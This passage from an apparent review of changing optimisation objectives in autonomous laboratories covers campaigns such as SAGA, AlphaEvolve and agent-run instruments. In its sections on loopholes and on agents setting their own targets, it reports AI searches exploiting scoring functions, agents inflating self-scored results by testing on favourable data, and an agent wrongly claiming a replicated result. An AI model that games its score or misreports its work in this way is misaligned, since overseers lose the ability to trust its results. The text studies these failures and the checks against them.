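The team also rescaled the score without changing the goal. The model predicted arctanh(2K − 1) instead of K, which rules out impossible predictions such as an efficiency above 100%. The transformation keeps the samples in the same order but changes the distances between them. It stretches both ends of the scale equally, so gains from 5% to 10% and from 90% to 95% each count as 0.37, while a gain from 45% to 50% counts as 0.10. This differs from the supplement's description, in which the transformation emphasises differences at the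 high end and minimizes those at the low end.

### Interventions that left the score alone

Two later interventions in the same campaign also preceded large improvements, and neither involved the objective.

At experiment 15,678, the team noticed that many shells made of stiffer plastics were failing the height check but passing the weight check. A shell of the right weight but the wrong height has probably been bent after printing. The laboratory had been heating the print bed to loosen finished parts, and the robot arm was deforming the warm plastic as it pulled them off. The researchers let these parts cool before removal, and the best efficiency then rose from 60% to 68% in a series of jumps. A new formula would not have helped, because the quality check was already rejecting the bent shells, which left the software with no usable results from those designs.

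At experiment 17,730, the team saw that the model's predictions for the best shells were systematically too low. They began choosing experiments with a model fitted only to data from near the best shell, and the campaign's best result rose from 70.6% to 75.2%. Repeats of the 75.2% design averaged 73.1%. The previous record for any material was 71.8%, for balsa wood.

A model's predictions can also make an attainable target look impossible. Snapp and Brown fitted a model to all 13,250 valid results, and its predictions levelled off at about 70%. An operator who trusted it might have concluded that 75% was impossible. Refitting the model to 4,060 results near the top improved its predictions for the best shells, but refitting it to only 410 made them worse again.

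The researchers made many other changes during the campaign. They used 23 different rules for choosing experiments, according to Snapp's thesis. They introduced new plastics, changed how the software sampled candidate designs, and added a rule that focused on low-density shapes after noticing that the best shells were all fairly light for their size. People also chose 730 of the valid experiments themselves, either on intuition or to check a result.

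They also extended the family of shapes by adding a wavy twist along the shell and later allowing it to be combined with a steady twist. When they analysed one of the best designs, its four-lobed outline and its two kinds of twist together accounted for 90% of its predicted advantage over a plain cylinder. So some of the features that made the final shells good came from people widening the search. Because so many changes overlapped, a given improvement can't be attributed to any single one.

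Snapp and colleagues observe that large jumps usually followed either luck or a human intervention. This describes the graph fairly, but it is weak evidence about what caused the jumps, because people tend to intervene when progress has stalled, and a stalled search sometimes recovers on its own.

### An advisor that watches for plateaus

Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, provide a comparison that the Boston record lacks, showing what happened when part of a change was not made. Their laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory coats chips with a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. The objective is the mobility of the charge carriers multiplied by the capacitance per unit volume. The software could vary the concentration of the solution, the temperature and speed of coating, and the width of tiny grooves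 in the chip, which gave 4,320 combinations.

An "AI advisor" monitors the campaign in the way that investment software monitors a portfolio. After each result it does the following:

1. It calculates whether the score is still improving.
2. It refits several kinds of prediction model and compares their accuracy.
3. It estimates how much each setting matters.
4. It displays all this on a live page, where the researchers can act on it or ignore it.

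The campaign began with 21 spread-out combinations of settings and then used a Gaussian process to choose new ones. Results improved at first, but after 12 experiments the advisor reported diminishing returns and suggested replacing the Gaussian process with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The researchers switched models and refined the ranges of the settings. About 20 experiments later, they had a film that scored 1,275 farads per centimetre per volt per second, about 30% above the Gaussian process's best and 2.5 times the value for films made by the usual spin-coating method.

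The team also continued the search with the old model, and the results of that search kept declining, which supports the change of model. The comparison doesn't show whether refining the ranges helped, because both searches used the refined ranges. The whole campaign took only 64 experiments, so luck may explain part of the difference between their results.

The objective stayed the same throughout. This kind of advisor is also unlikely to detect a flawed objective. Jie Xu, who led the work, explains in the University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* that it prompts the researchers when it detects a decline in performance. A search that has found a loophole in the objective produces a rising score, which the advisor would treat as progress. To catch that, it would have to monitor something outside the objective, as the performance gamut does.

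The score in this campaign did hide some information, because the product of mobility and capacitance doesn't show which of the two is low. After the search, the team measured the two properties separately for ten representative films and one spin-coated film. The films fell into three groups: the best had high mobility and high capacitance, another group had low mobility and high capacitance, and the rest had medium mobility and low capacitance. In Boston the missing information was already in the stored curves, but here it took two additional kinds of measurement, which would have slowed every experiment if they had been included in the loop.

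### Changing the target at the microscope

Microscopists are used to changing their objective during a session, as when an operator scanning a sample sees something odd and goes to look at it. Barakati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy*, argue that people who analyse images by hand already follow an unwritten reward. If so, objectives have always shifted at the microscope without leaving any record. An automated microscope needs a written reward, which at least makes changes to it visible.

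Liu and colleagues list the score among the controls that an operator can adjust during an automated experiment. Their microscope recorded voltage loops from a ferroelectric film, as in the target-voting study. A script can score a loop by its area, its height or its coercive field (the voltage needed to reverse the polarisation), and the operator can switch between these scores with one line of code.

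The group then tested how useful data collected for one score would be for another. Using a complete set of stored measurements from a lead titanate film, they had the software choose 200 points to learn about loop area. They then trained new models on the same points to predict loop height and the coercive field across the film. The predicted maps of loop height improved at about the same rate as those of loop area, while those of the coercive field showed a slightly different trend. The researchers say area and height probably reflect the same physical mechanism, whereas the coercive field depends on another.

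Earlier choices of where to measure should therefore remain useful when a team switches to a closely related property, but be less useful when the new property is unrelated. This test covers a single film, and the score changed after the measurements rather than during a live session.

In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, Kalinin (2026) treats a small edit to the score as a change of scientific objective. The study's stored spectra record how much energy electrons lose as they pass near tiny particles, and the score is the signal between 0.52 and 0.70 electronvolts. Moving that window to between 0.8 and 1.0 electronvolts produces a different map, with different places that look worth visiting.

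The same study compares two broader goals, finding the strongest response in the sample and learning how the response depends on the local structure. The two goals favoured different surrogate models and different rules for choosing measurements. A scientist who starts by looking for the strongest response and then wants to know why it is strong may therefore have to change the model or the measurement rule as well as the score.

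Both studies use stored data, because researchers can compare several paths through the same sample only that way. The voting system that Biswas and colleagues tested in 2023 comes closer to a live revision, because the scientist reshaped the target while the microscope was running. But this was a planned stage of the campaign, not a response to a problem with the score.

### Loopholes that forced a rewrite

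The clearest cases of exploitation come from software, where a search can test thousands of candidates and record exactly what each one did.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for solutions to mathematical problems by writing and rewriting computer programs. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores each new program. The system can't edit the scoring function. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

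Loopholes were a frequent problem. One program defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant, so the scoring function ran as written but returned a wrong answer. Another user reported that often, when the search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". The developers had added an automatic reviewer that checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started. It caught many common ones, but new ones still appeared during the runs.

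The mathematicians learned to expect this. They typically started a short run, watched how the system used the score, and then restarted with a modified version. They committed to a run lasting days only after several such rounds. Some also asked for a second number as a check, such as the best score among solutions that broke no rules. Because they restarted so often, people lost track of how their experiments differed.

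As in Boston, the users also had trouble with scores that gave too little information. One user was trying to cut all the edges of a geometric figure with as few planes as possible. The score was the number of planes, so a near miss could score the same as a hopeless attempt. The user suggested partial scores, such as 5.1 for a six-plane solution that was close to needing only five, but warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that complete solutions would still rank first.

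Partial credit is a common fix for an uninformative score, but it can easily create a loophole. Barakati and colleagues cite a theorem from reinforcement learning that extra rewards don't change which behaviour is best if they depend only on progress, so that an agent loses them when it moves backwards. The theorem covers agents that collect rewards over many steps, so its guarantee doesn't apply when a laboratory gives partial credit to a finished sample. The laboratory should therefore check that no incomplete sample can outscore a complete one.

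The second case comes from Meta, where engineers used language-model agents to improve the model that ranks search suggestions. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports that the first version of the system tried to raise a standard measure of how well the model predicts clicks. It tested 64 changes to the ranking of suggestions shown before a user types anything, and kept 10. But gains on this measure did not reliably benefit users. The engineers found that the measure gave too much weight to searches that were trivially easy to predict because the user was plainly heading for one particular page.

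They replaced it with a weighted prediction error, where lower is better:

0.3 × (error on clicks) + 0.7 × (error on what users do after clicking).

The engineers chose the weights by looking at which measures had tracked real user behaviour in earlier experiments. Under the new objective, the agents tested 1,097 changes and kept 325. When Meta tried the final model on live traffic, people searched 0.23% more, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points.

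The proportion of changes kept rose from 15.6% to 29.6%, but Li and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison. The second version also tested several changes in parallel and gave the agents better-organised information about past failures. A change that counts as a success under one score might not count under the other, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The live test is much better evidence because it measured something the agents were not optimising. It shows that the second campaign produced a better model, but not how much of the improvement came from the new objective.

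The new objective was also incomplete because it didn't account for speed. The improved model made suggestions appear more slowly, which the engineers noticed because they tracked loading time separately. They decided that the improvement was worth the delay. A rewritten objective can still be incomplete, so the checks that exposed the first problem should stay in place.

The physical experiments covered so far are only partly comparable. The perovskite campaigns, in which films that were already yellow scored as stable, were simulations. The robot-pushing team reweighted its formula to match its expert's choices, and the 3D-printing team closed the slow-printing loophole in advance.

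Physical loopholes may really be less common. A program that writes code can redefine "length", whereas a Gaussian process choosing a temperature and a flow rate can only pick values within set ranges. The Gaussian process also gets perhaps a hundred attempts, while a software search may get many thousands. The Boston campaign was unusually long for a laboratory, but the team had abandoned raw energy as a score before the software had made most of its choices.

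Some cases probably also never reach print. A laboratory that discovers a loophole after 20 experiments can start again, as the mathematicians did. The paper then describes the second run and either mentions the first as "preliminary work" or omits it. Even the Boston team, which was unusually open about its interventions, described only one change of score in the main text and left the rest to a supplementary table. Supplementary material is therefore the first place to check whether an objective was rewritten.

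## AI agents that rewrite the objective themselves

In the campaigns described so far, people noticed that an objective was wrong and wrote the new one. In 2025 and 2026, several groups gave part of this work to agents, which are language models that can run code, search the web and operate other software. Some agents propose a new objective and write the script that computes it, while others only carry out a change that a scientist has asked for.

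### How SAGA revises its objectives

The system that goes furthest is SAGA, which Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) present in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, such as a potent and safe antibiotic that chemists can make, and may add some starting objectives. Four modules then take turns:

1. The planner compares the goal with the latest results and proposes objectives. Each has a description, a direction (maximize or minimize) and, if needed, a weight.
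2. The implementer turns each objective into a scoring program. If no existing program fits, it searches the web for a method, writes the code and tests it on sample candidates. If it finds no reliable way to compute an objective, it sends the objective back to the planner.
3. The optimizer searches for candidates that score well. In the default version, a language model proposes new candidates based on the best ones so far, the scoring programs rate them all, and the top ones go into the next round.
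4. The analyser tracks the scores, examines individual candidates with code of its own, and writes a report on what looks wrong. It then either passes the report to the planner or ends the run.

The third step is the inner loop, which changes the candidates while the objectives stay fixed. The four steps together form the outer loop, which changes the objectives. In the Boston energy-absorption campaign, Bayesian optimization changed the candidates and the researchers changed the objectives.

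SAGA has three modes. In co-pilot mode, scientists can accept or rewrite both the analyser's report and the planner's objectives. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report, and in autopilot mode, they give no input on either.

The search for antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli* began with objectives that included high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity and novelty. SAGA multiplied the scores so that a low score on any one objective would sharply reduce the combined score. For example, with invented numbers, a molecule scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.08, while one scoring 0.5 on all three gets 0.13.

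Multiplying scores protects only the properties that are scored. When Du and colleagues ran the optimizer alone with fixed objectives, it raised predicted activity but produced molecules with much lower drug-likeness, a measure of how closely a molecule's properties resemble those of existing drugs. In autopilot mode, the analyser reported that activity and drug-likeness were moving in opposite directions and that the top molecules overused chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. The planner added a score for metabolic stability and a drug-likeness filter, and later molecules improved on both. Experts afterwards checked the stability score and found it correct.

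The group also gave the autopilot's objectives to REINVENT4, an established molecule generator, and REINVENT4's results improved too. This suggests that the new objectives helped regardless of which program did the searching.

Du and colleagues judged the molecules by 11 computed measures that they hid from SAGA during the runs, but several of these cover the same properties as the objectives. An agent that adds a drug-likeness objective will naturally do better on a drug-likeness measure. The comparison therefore shows that SAGA can anticipate what a chemist would check, which is useful, but it can't show whether the molecules kill bacteria.

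### What the laboratory tests add

SAGA revised its objectives entirely on a computer, before the laboratory work began, and the laboratory results did not change any objective. Two companies made the 28 top-ranked molecules, and the group tested them on *E. coli* together with a helper compound that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to cross. Four of the molecules reduced growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre.

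One of the four also worked at 16 micrograms per millilitre, but the other three needed the full 128. Only compound 8 showed little toxicity to two types of human cell at its effective dose. Its structure is unlike that of any known antibiotic. Du and colleagues treat it as a starting point and say that it needs to be more potent and better at entering bacteria.

The second laboratory test was of nanobodies, small antibodies designed here to bind PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. Three of the 24 designs bound it, with dissociation constants of 300 to 400 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding). SAGA's combined score ranked these three significantly higher than the rest (p = 0.03), but no individual measure did. This result is fragile because there were only three binders. If one had ranked two or three places lower, the p-value would have exceeded 0.05.

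The paper describes the combined score as autonomously constructed, but people probably influenced the designs. In semi-pilot mode, scientists pointed out that one loop of the nanobody looked unstable. SAGA responded by giving stability more weight or by allowing the loop to form a helix. The best binder is predicted to have a helix in that loop.

All the molecules and nanobodies in these tests came from SAGA, with none from the fixed-objective version for comparison. The tests therefore show that SAGA can produce working candidates, but not that revising the objectives produced more of them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that SAGA depends on objectives a computer can evaluate, and name physical experiments as the next step.

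### An agent running real instruments

In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to two physical platforms. The agent leaves most choices of experiment to ordinary Bayesian optimization. It writes a program that runs the search and intervenes when something needs interpretation or a change of plan. A separate service stores the results, so the agent can end one campaign and start another with the old data.

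The first platform mixes liquids and photographs droplets to measure their contact angle, the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface beneath it. The operator asked for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets had a contact angle of 65 degrees, plus or minus 1.

The agent's program recorded every failed experiment as 180 degrees, an extremely poor result. The first failure was a recipe with 60% ethanol, which the platform could not make. The false 180 steered the search away from ethanol, and the next eight recipes all contained less than 20%. Two other failures came from recipes with 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results at that stage. The platform could make these recipes, but the camera software failed to find the droplet's outline.

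According to the paper's abstract, the agent identified and corrected a measurement failure. In the full account, however, the experimentalist found the physical cause, a backlight that had shifted slightly, and did not tell the agent about it. The agent corrected a mistake in its own program, which had treated failed readings as bad results instead of missing data. It proposed a new run that started from the 18 valid results, retried failed readings and left any remaining gaps blank. The operator approved, and the next five experiments ran without a failure.

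The best angle fell from 71.4 degrees at the start to 68.1. With time for one more experiment, the agent chose the most ethanol the platform could handle and got 67.8. Möller and colleagues call this just outside the target, but it is 1.8 degrees above the top of a window 2 degrees wide. Because the best result came at the ethanol limit, the agent concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach 65 degrees. It recommended a different formulation and repeat measurements, which matter because the case for giving up on 65 degrees depends heavily on that one final reading.

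The second campaign lasted five days and used a reactor that pumps chemicals past lights. The operator wanted a high yield and "greener" conditions but gave no formula for greenness, so the agent wrote one that penalised using catalyst, reagents and light. According to Möller and colleagues, this formula closely resembles scores that people had designed for earlier campaigns on similar equipment.

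This green score depends only on the settings, not on how much product comes out. The greenest experiment scored a perfect 100 and had a yield of 15.2%. If the score were the only objective, the best strategy would be to use almost nothing, even though that would make almost no product. Having yield as a second objective prevented that.

After 20 valid experiments, the operator decided to optimize for yield alone. The agent transferred the results to a new campaign, and within three experiments the best yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8%, while the green score of the best-yielding recipe fell from 82.5 to 74.4. Because the operator chose the new objective and the agent implemented it, the higher yield is little evidence of the agent's ability to choose goals.

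A campaign directed by people on the same platform reached 70.9% in 50 experiments. It had reached 63.9% when its consumables had cost as much as those for the agent's campaign. The agent's campaign stopped after 23 experiments and cost 13% less overall, mainly because it was shorter.

"Adapting the campaign" can describe three quite different things here:

| Kind of change | What happened | Who noticed the need | Who decided |
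|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a measurement or its record | Failed readings stopped counting as 180 degrees | The agent, while the experimentalist found the backlight fault | The operator approved the agent's plan |
| Changing the target | Yield and greenness became yield alone | The operator | The operator |
| Proposing a new problem | The agent advised a different formulation | The agent | The agent left it to the operator |

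Only the second revised the objective. The repair made the data more accurate but kept the 65-degree goal, and the advice about a new formulation was for after the campaign. In a simulated search for catalyst ingredients, the agent came closer to criticising an objective when it noticed that a score for molecular bulk was uninformative. It recommended stopping because further calculations were adding little.

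### Who changed the goal at the X-ray beamline

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) recorded who decided what in much more detail. One scientist worked with a team of agents over three sessions at a synchrotron, a large facility that produces intense X-rays. A lead agent passed the scientist's requests to specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, ran the Gaussian process and plotted the results. The main sample was a film of tiny rods, some upright and some lying flat.

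The first session began with one objective, the fitted strength of an X-ray peak that upright rods produce. During the session, the team revised the objective by adding a second one, the highest intensity along an arc of the X-ray pattern. It also changed the region of the sample to scan and the model of measurement noise, but these changes did not revise the objective.

In the second session, the scientist noticed an extra peak in one of the patterns. The lead agent asked the analysis agent to investigate. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak, so the agent estimated the peak's position from a plot and wrote a second script that located it. The peak then became the new objective. Later the scientist asked to trace the edge of the region containing the peak instead of finding its brightest point. The first measurement under the new rule came 21 minutes after the request.

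Over the three sessions, the scientist asked for 23 changes to the running loop, including new objectives, noise models and search regions. For half of them, the first measurement came within 22 minutes. The group estimates that such changes used to take a few hours each, and that complex ones could be delayed for months until the next visit to the facility.

The logs contain every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents themselves, as well as the changes they made with their editing tools. After the sessions, an auditing agent sorted the contents into ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and traced the connections between them. The lead agent made 53–58% of all decisions, and the scientist 31–38%. The scientist also proposed about a fifth of the ideas, and these led to code changes more often than the agents' ideas did.

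These percentages don't show who chose the objectives. The audit labels decisions as operational, methodological or scientific, but it has no category for a change of goal, and a minor decision about file handling counts as much as a new objective. Luthra and colleagues describe the objectives as human-defined, and the timing data cover changes the scientist requested. Most plausibly, the scientist set the goals while the agents made most of the decisions about how to pursue them.

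A Claude model audited agents that also ran on a Claude model, so the group had two OpenAI models and human annotators recheck samples. The OpenAI models confirmed 79–94% of the traced connections, and the human annotators confirmed 62–86%. The main patterns held up under these checks, but they come from one scientist at one beamline.

### Should an agent set its own target?

Speed is the clearest argument for letting agents revise objectives. When instrument time is scarce, a change may be worth making if it takes 20 minutes but not if it takes half a day. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis study of 160 experiments in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning and an agent spent about one hour. But in the same study, the language model concentrated on a narrow range of recipes and made mistakes that only human inspection caught. The experts found a catalyst that was more active on average.

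Agents also tend to leave better records of changes to the objective. SAGA has to describe a new objective and turn it into code before the optimizer can use it, so every revision has an exact definition, whereas most of the Boston team's changes of score appear only in a supplementary table. However, an agent's records may not show the real reason for a change. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* that an agent's account of its own reasoning can be biased.

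The main argument against letting an agent change its own objective is that it could make the target easier to meet. It could widen a tolerance, lower a weight or replace a strict measure with a lenient one, and it might give a sensible explanation each time. In SAGA's search for magnets with a secure supply of raw materials, the user specified an index of supply risk. In semi-pilot mode, the planner introduced a different index that directly penalises rare-earth elements. Du and colleagues think the new index may be better, and it may well be, but a planner with this freedom could also replace the user's measure with a worse one. SAGA also reduces the weight of an objective, or caps it, once its own analysis indicates that the search has optimised it enough.

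The same risk would arise if the target adjusted itself to the data. Frost, Karlsen and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Energetically Driven Structure Matching for Autonomous Total X-ray Scattering Experiments*, for a laboratory that makes gold nanoparticles to match a simulated X-ray pattern. They have good reason to, because patterns simulated from idealized particles can be unrealistic. When they matched such patterns to real data, the estimated particles had only about half as many atoms as those in their most realistic model.

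Simulating the intended shape more accurately would correct the target, but switching to whichever shape best fits the latest particles would shrink the gap between target and result even if the particles hadn't improved. A team building this system should therefore log these two kinds of update separately.

None of these studies reports an agent making its own target easier. When La Agente Óptima missed its target of 65 degrees, it reported the miss and did not change the target. However, Luthra and colleagues describe a related study by Zhong and colleagues in which agents had to improve scientific machine-learning models. When the agents could score their own work, they inflated the results, for instance by testing on a favourable part of the data.

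Reed and colleagues take the opposite approach to SAGA. In their framework, PhysKit, the researcher and the agent agree on a goal and a scoring program, test the program on cases with known answers, and then lock both, so the agent can propose solutions but can't change how they are scored.

Locking the score keeps the agent from weakening it but doesn't make it a good score. In one simulated campaign, an agent searched for sequences of pulses that protect the spins in a quantum sensor from disturbances. The top-scoring sequence had an error 753 times smaller than that of the best published sequence. The researchers then gave each spin its own random disturbance, which the locked score did not include. Even at modest levels of this disturbance, the top-scoring sequence did worse than the published one. Another sequence had a lower score but beat the published one at every disturbance level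 tested. The agent had also warned that the top-scoring sequence did poorly in separate robustness tests.

Agents are therefore probably most useful for finding faults in an objective and drafting alternatives, while a person decides whether to adopt them. Co-pilot mode and the contact-angle campaign both worked roughly this way. Approval takes a few minutes, far less than the time agents save on coding.

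### What counts as an independent check

Showing that a new objective is better requires a check that the agent could not see or alter, and that measures what the scientists wanted without relying on the new objective. A person's approval is not enough. SAGA's tests on live bacteria meet this standard, but its hidden computed measures meet it only partly because they overlap with the objectives.

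Reed and colleagues also had an agent set up a magnetic resonance spectrometer and improve its precision, which took 151 experiments. A separate audit recalculated all 34 scored results from the raw data. It confirmed the calculation of the best one, an uncertainty of 0.97 hertz, but rejected the agent's claim to have replicated that result. The paper reports both this figure, which was the best of ten runs with identical settings, and the median of those runs, 1.47 hertz.

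A second agent can do some of this checking. Reed and colleagues recommend that it not see the first agent's reasoning and that it preferably run on a different language model. The evidence it checks probably matters even more. At the beamline, the lead agent read the settings and confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was 0.01 millimetres. The scientist looked at a map of the measured points and saw that they still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, which exposed a fault in the code. A second agent reading the same settings would probably have repeated the lead agent's mistake.

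The most direct test of a revised objective is to make the top candidates under both the old and new versions and have someone compare them without knowing which version each came from. For the antibiotics, the comparison could use bacterial growth, toxicity to human cells and ease of synthesis.

Such a test can require many molecules. Four of SAGA's 28 molecules passed the first growth test, a rate of 14%. If the old objective's true rate were 5%, the group would need about 150 molecules from each version of the objective to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the amount of growth, instead of counting passes and failures, would usually require fewer.

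## How to revise an objective without losing the earlier data

A change of objective makes the old scores outdated, but the settings, samples and raw measurements behind them are as good as before. How much of the earlier work the team can reuse depends mainly on what it stored.

In an invented example, a laboratory makes conductive films, and its objective is the conductivity that a probe measures on each one. The first five films score 40, 55, 62, 78 and 90. Someone then looks at the photographs and sees that the last three films have cracked badly. The probe touches only an intact patch, so cracks don't lower the score. The settings that make the patches conduct well also make the film crack. The team changes the objective to conductivity multiplied by the fraction of the surface that the film covers, and makes three more films.

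| Film | Objective that chose it | Conductivity (old score) | Covered fraction | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 38.0 |
| 2 | Version 1 | 55 | 0.90 | 49.5 |
| 3 | Version 1 | 62 | 0.70 | 43.4 |
| 4 | Version 1 | 78 | 0.45 | 35.1 |
| 5 | Version 1 | 90 | 0.30 | 27.0 |
| 6 | Version 2 | 58 | 0.92 | 53.4 |
| 7 | Version 2 | 63 | 0.93 | 58.6 |
| 8 | Version 2 | 66 | 0.94 | 62.0 |

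Film 5 has the best old score and the worst new one.

### The order of work

A careful revision goes like this:

1. Decide whether the machines should pause or continue.
2. Check that the objective is really at fault.
3. Write down the new objective and the reason for it, before calculating which samples it favours.
4. Re-score every past experiment from its raw data.
5. Refit the surrogate model to the new scores.
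6. Run some experiments in regions where the old score never led.
7. Resume under a new version number.

If the change takes an hour, the machines can keep running, as they did for Snapp and Brown. If it takes two days and a film takes five minutes, the software could make more than 500 cracked films in the meantime. To avoid this, the team can pause the loop or give the machines work that will be useful under any formula. Repeats of earlier settings show how noisy the measurement is, and films spread evenly over the range of settings provide useful data for fitting whichever model comes next.

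For the second step, raw data often show whether a strange result is real. In the flow-chemistry campaign of Möller and colleagues, the first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero. Either the reaction had made no product or the analysis had missed it. At the operator's request, the agent examined the stored spectrum and found a strong signal from another compound but none where the product's signal should have been. The zero was therefore real, and the team had no reason to change how it calculated yield. In the film example, the photographs suggest that the score does need to change, because coverage falls from 0.90 to 0.30 as the score rises from 55 to 90.

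### Why the formula comes before the ranking

The team could penalise cracks more or less severely by raising the covered fraction to a power. With a power of 1, film 2 is the best of the first five. With a power of 0.5, film 4 ranks first, by 52.3 to 52.2, although it covers less than half the surface. With a power of 0.25, film 5 ranks first again. A team that tries several powers and looks at each ranking can easily choose a power that favours a film it already likes.

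The team should therefore choose the power based on what the film is for. If bare areas contribute nothing and covered areas contribute in proportion to their size, a power of 1 is the natural choice. The team could also keep conductivity as the score and require at least 90% coverage. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* that treating a measured quantity as a goal or as a limit is a modelling choice that the experiment doesn't determine.

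The written record needs the exact formula with its units, the reason for the change, the samples that prompted it, the date and the name of whoever decided. This prevents anyone from adjusting the penalty after seeing the new ranking, though the decision still isn't blind, because the team already knows which films cracked.

### Re-scoring from raw data

Re-scoring means using stored raw data to compute the new objective for experiments run under the old one. For the films, a program measures the covered fraction in each photograph and multiplies it by the conductivity. Recalculating the old scores first is worthwhile, because if film 5 doesn't score 90 again, the script or the files have changed, and the new scores would contain the same error. The same version of the new script should then process all the films, because even a small change in what counts as a crack would shift the scores.

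Re-scoring earlier data usually takes very little work, as in the target-voting system that Biswas and colleagues built for a microscope. While voting continues, however, their published algorithm scores each new spectrum against the current target and adds the result to the list without recomputing the earlier scores. The model therefore learns for a while from scores based on slightly different targets. This may do little harm when the target changes gradually.

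If the team in the film example left the first five scores alone and scored only new films with the new formula, the model would receive a score of 90 for film 5 and 53.4 for film 6, and would send the search back towards cracked films. An acquisition function such as expected improvement would also compare every candidate with a record of 90, so even film 8, at 62.0, would not count as an improvement.

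Failed experiments need rescoring too. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a common method called floor padding, which gives a failed experiment the worst valid score so far. That score depends on the formula. Suppose an earlier film had peeled off completely and received a 40, the lowest score at the time. The lowest valid score under the new formula is 27.0, so the failed film should now receive 27.0. If it keeps its 40, it will rank above films 1, 4 and 5.

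How easily a laboratory can revise an objective depends largely on how it stores its data. Brunzema and colleagues built an optimization program called lenz that keeps each measured quantity separately in one log and rebuilds its models from that log as needed. A change of objective then alters how the program uses the log but doesn't invalidate anything in it. A second log records events during the run. This design preserves only the quantities that someone chose to measure. Covered fraction was not among them when the laboratory made films 1 to 5, so the laboratory had to recover it from the photographs. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend linking every score to the conditions actually used, the raw measurement, the analysis procedure and the state of the instrument.

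### Refitting the model

The simplest way to refit is to train one surrogate model on the new scores. The alternative is to model conductivity and coverage separately and apply the formula to the predictions, as in the two-stage design for learning a scientist's preferences. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives the matching version of expected improvement:

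EI(x) = E[max(u(h(x)) − f\*, 0)].

Here h(x) is the list of measurements that settings x would produce, u is the formula that turns them into a score, and f\* is the best score so far. After the revision, f\* must be reset from 90 to 49.5. With separate models for the measurements, the next change of formula needs only a new u. The team can also see why a recipe scores badly, for example whether a predicted score of 35 reflects low conductivity or a cracked film.

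Fernandes Junior, Langerak and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design*, tested a mid-run change of objective on mathematical functions. The score was a weighted sum of two sources, and halfway through a 40-step search the weights changed from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.35 and 0.65. The group compared four responses over 100 runs: starting again, keeping the old scores, recomputing them with the new weights, and using a separate model for each source. Separate models did best, starting closer to the new optimum and keeping a lower error afterwards.

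Part of that advantage may have come from the restart. The version with separate models also restarted from 20 points chosen by expected improvement, a step missing from the descriptions of the other three. In another of the group's tests, where the weights stayed fixed and every source had data at every point, separate models and a single combined model produced identical searches. Recomputing the scores may therefore work nearly as well as using separate models when the objective is a weighted sum. The case for separate models is stronger when the formula multiplies its parts or when some samples lack one of the measurements.

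### When nobody can re-score the old data

If the laboratory had kept only the scores 40, 55, 62, 78 and 90, it could not calculate the coverage from them. If the films still existed, the team could photograph them, although they might have cracked further in storage. Otherwise, it could discard the old scores, treat them as results from a related task, or give them less weight.

Discarding the earlier data is safest if the old score had a loophole and the experiments were cheap, but it is often wasteful if the old and new goals overlap. In a test by Fernandes Junior and colleagues, the score gained and lost sources of feedback over four phases. The search that discarded its data at each change did worst, and one that kept its earlier evaluations did moderately well. The test functions had no loophole, though, so the old data were never badly misleading. A team that discards only some of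 its data should choose which results to drop by their region of the search space, not by their score. Snapp and Brown find it easier to justify leaving out a result because of its settings than because of its value, since a rare excellent sample can look like an outlier.

A related-task model estimates the correlation ρ between the old and new scores. *Warm Starting Bayesian Optimization* (Poloczek, Wang and Frazier, 2016) uses such a model for earlier optimization problems that nobody can run again, and the same is true of an abandoned objective. The benefit depends on ρ. If the old score at some settings is known exactly, the uncertainty about the new score there falls to √(1 − ρ²) of its previous value, which is 44% when ρ is 0.9 but 87% when ρ is 0.5.

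To estimate the correlation, the software needs samples with both scores, but a loophole in the old objective can make the estimate misleading. Films 6, 7 and 8 have both scores, and the correlation across them is above 0.99. From those three, the model would predict a very high new score for film 5, which scored 90 under the old objective. Across the first five films, however, the correlation is −0.67. The scores agree closely for films 6, 7 and 8 because all three films are intact. Before relying on the old scores, the team should remake one or two of the films that scored highest under the old objective and measure them under the new one.

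Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a milder failure in a search for alloys that stay magnetic at high temperatures. Earlier data on the strength of the alloys' magnetism sped up the search, while data on another magnetic property, used alone, slowed it down. They recommend comparing any model that uses earlier data with one trained only on current data, and giving the old data less weight once they stop helping.

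Giving old data less weight usually means assigning them a larger noise variance than the new data. Suppose the model's prior mean for film 5's settings is 50. If the noise variance is a tenth of the prior variance, a recorded score of 90 raises the prediction to 86. If the noise variance is four times the prior variance, the prediction rises only to 58. The film's true score under the new objective is 27, so the lower weight reduces the error, but the old score still moves the prediction in the wrong direction.

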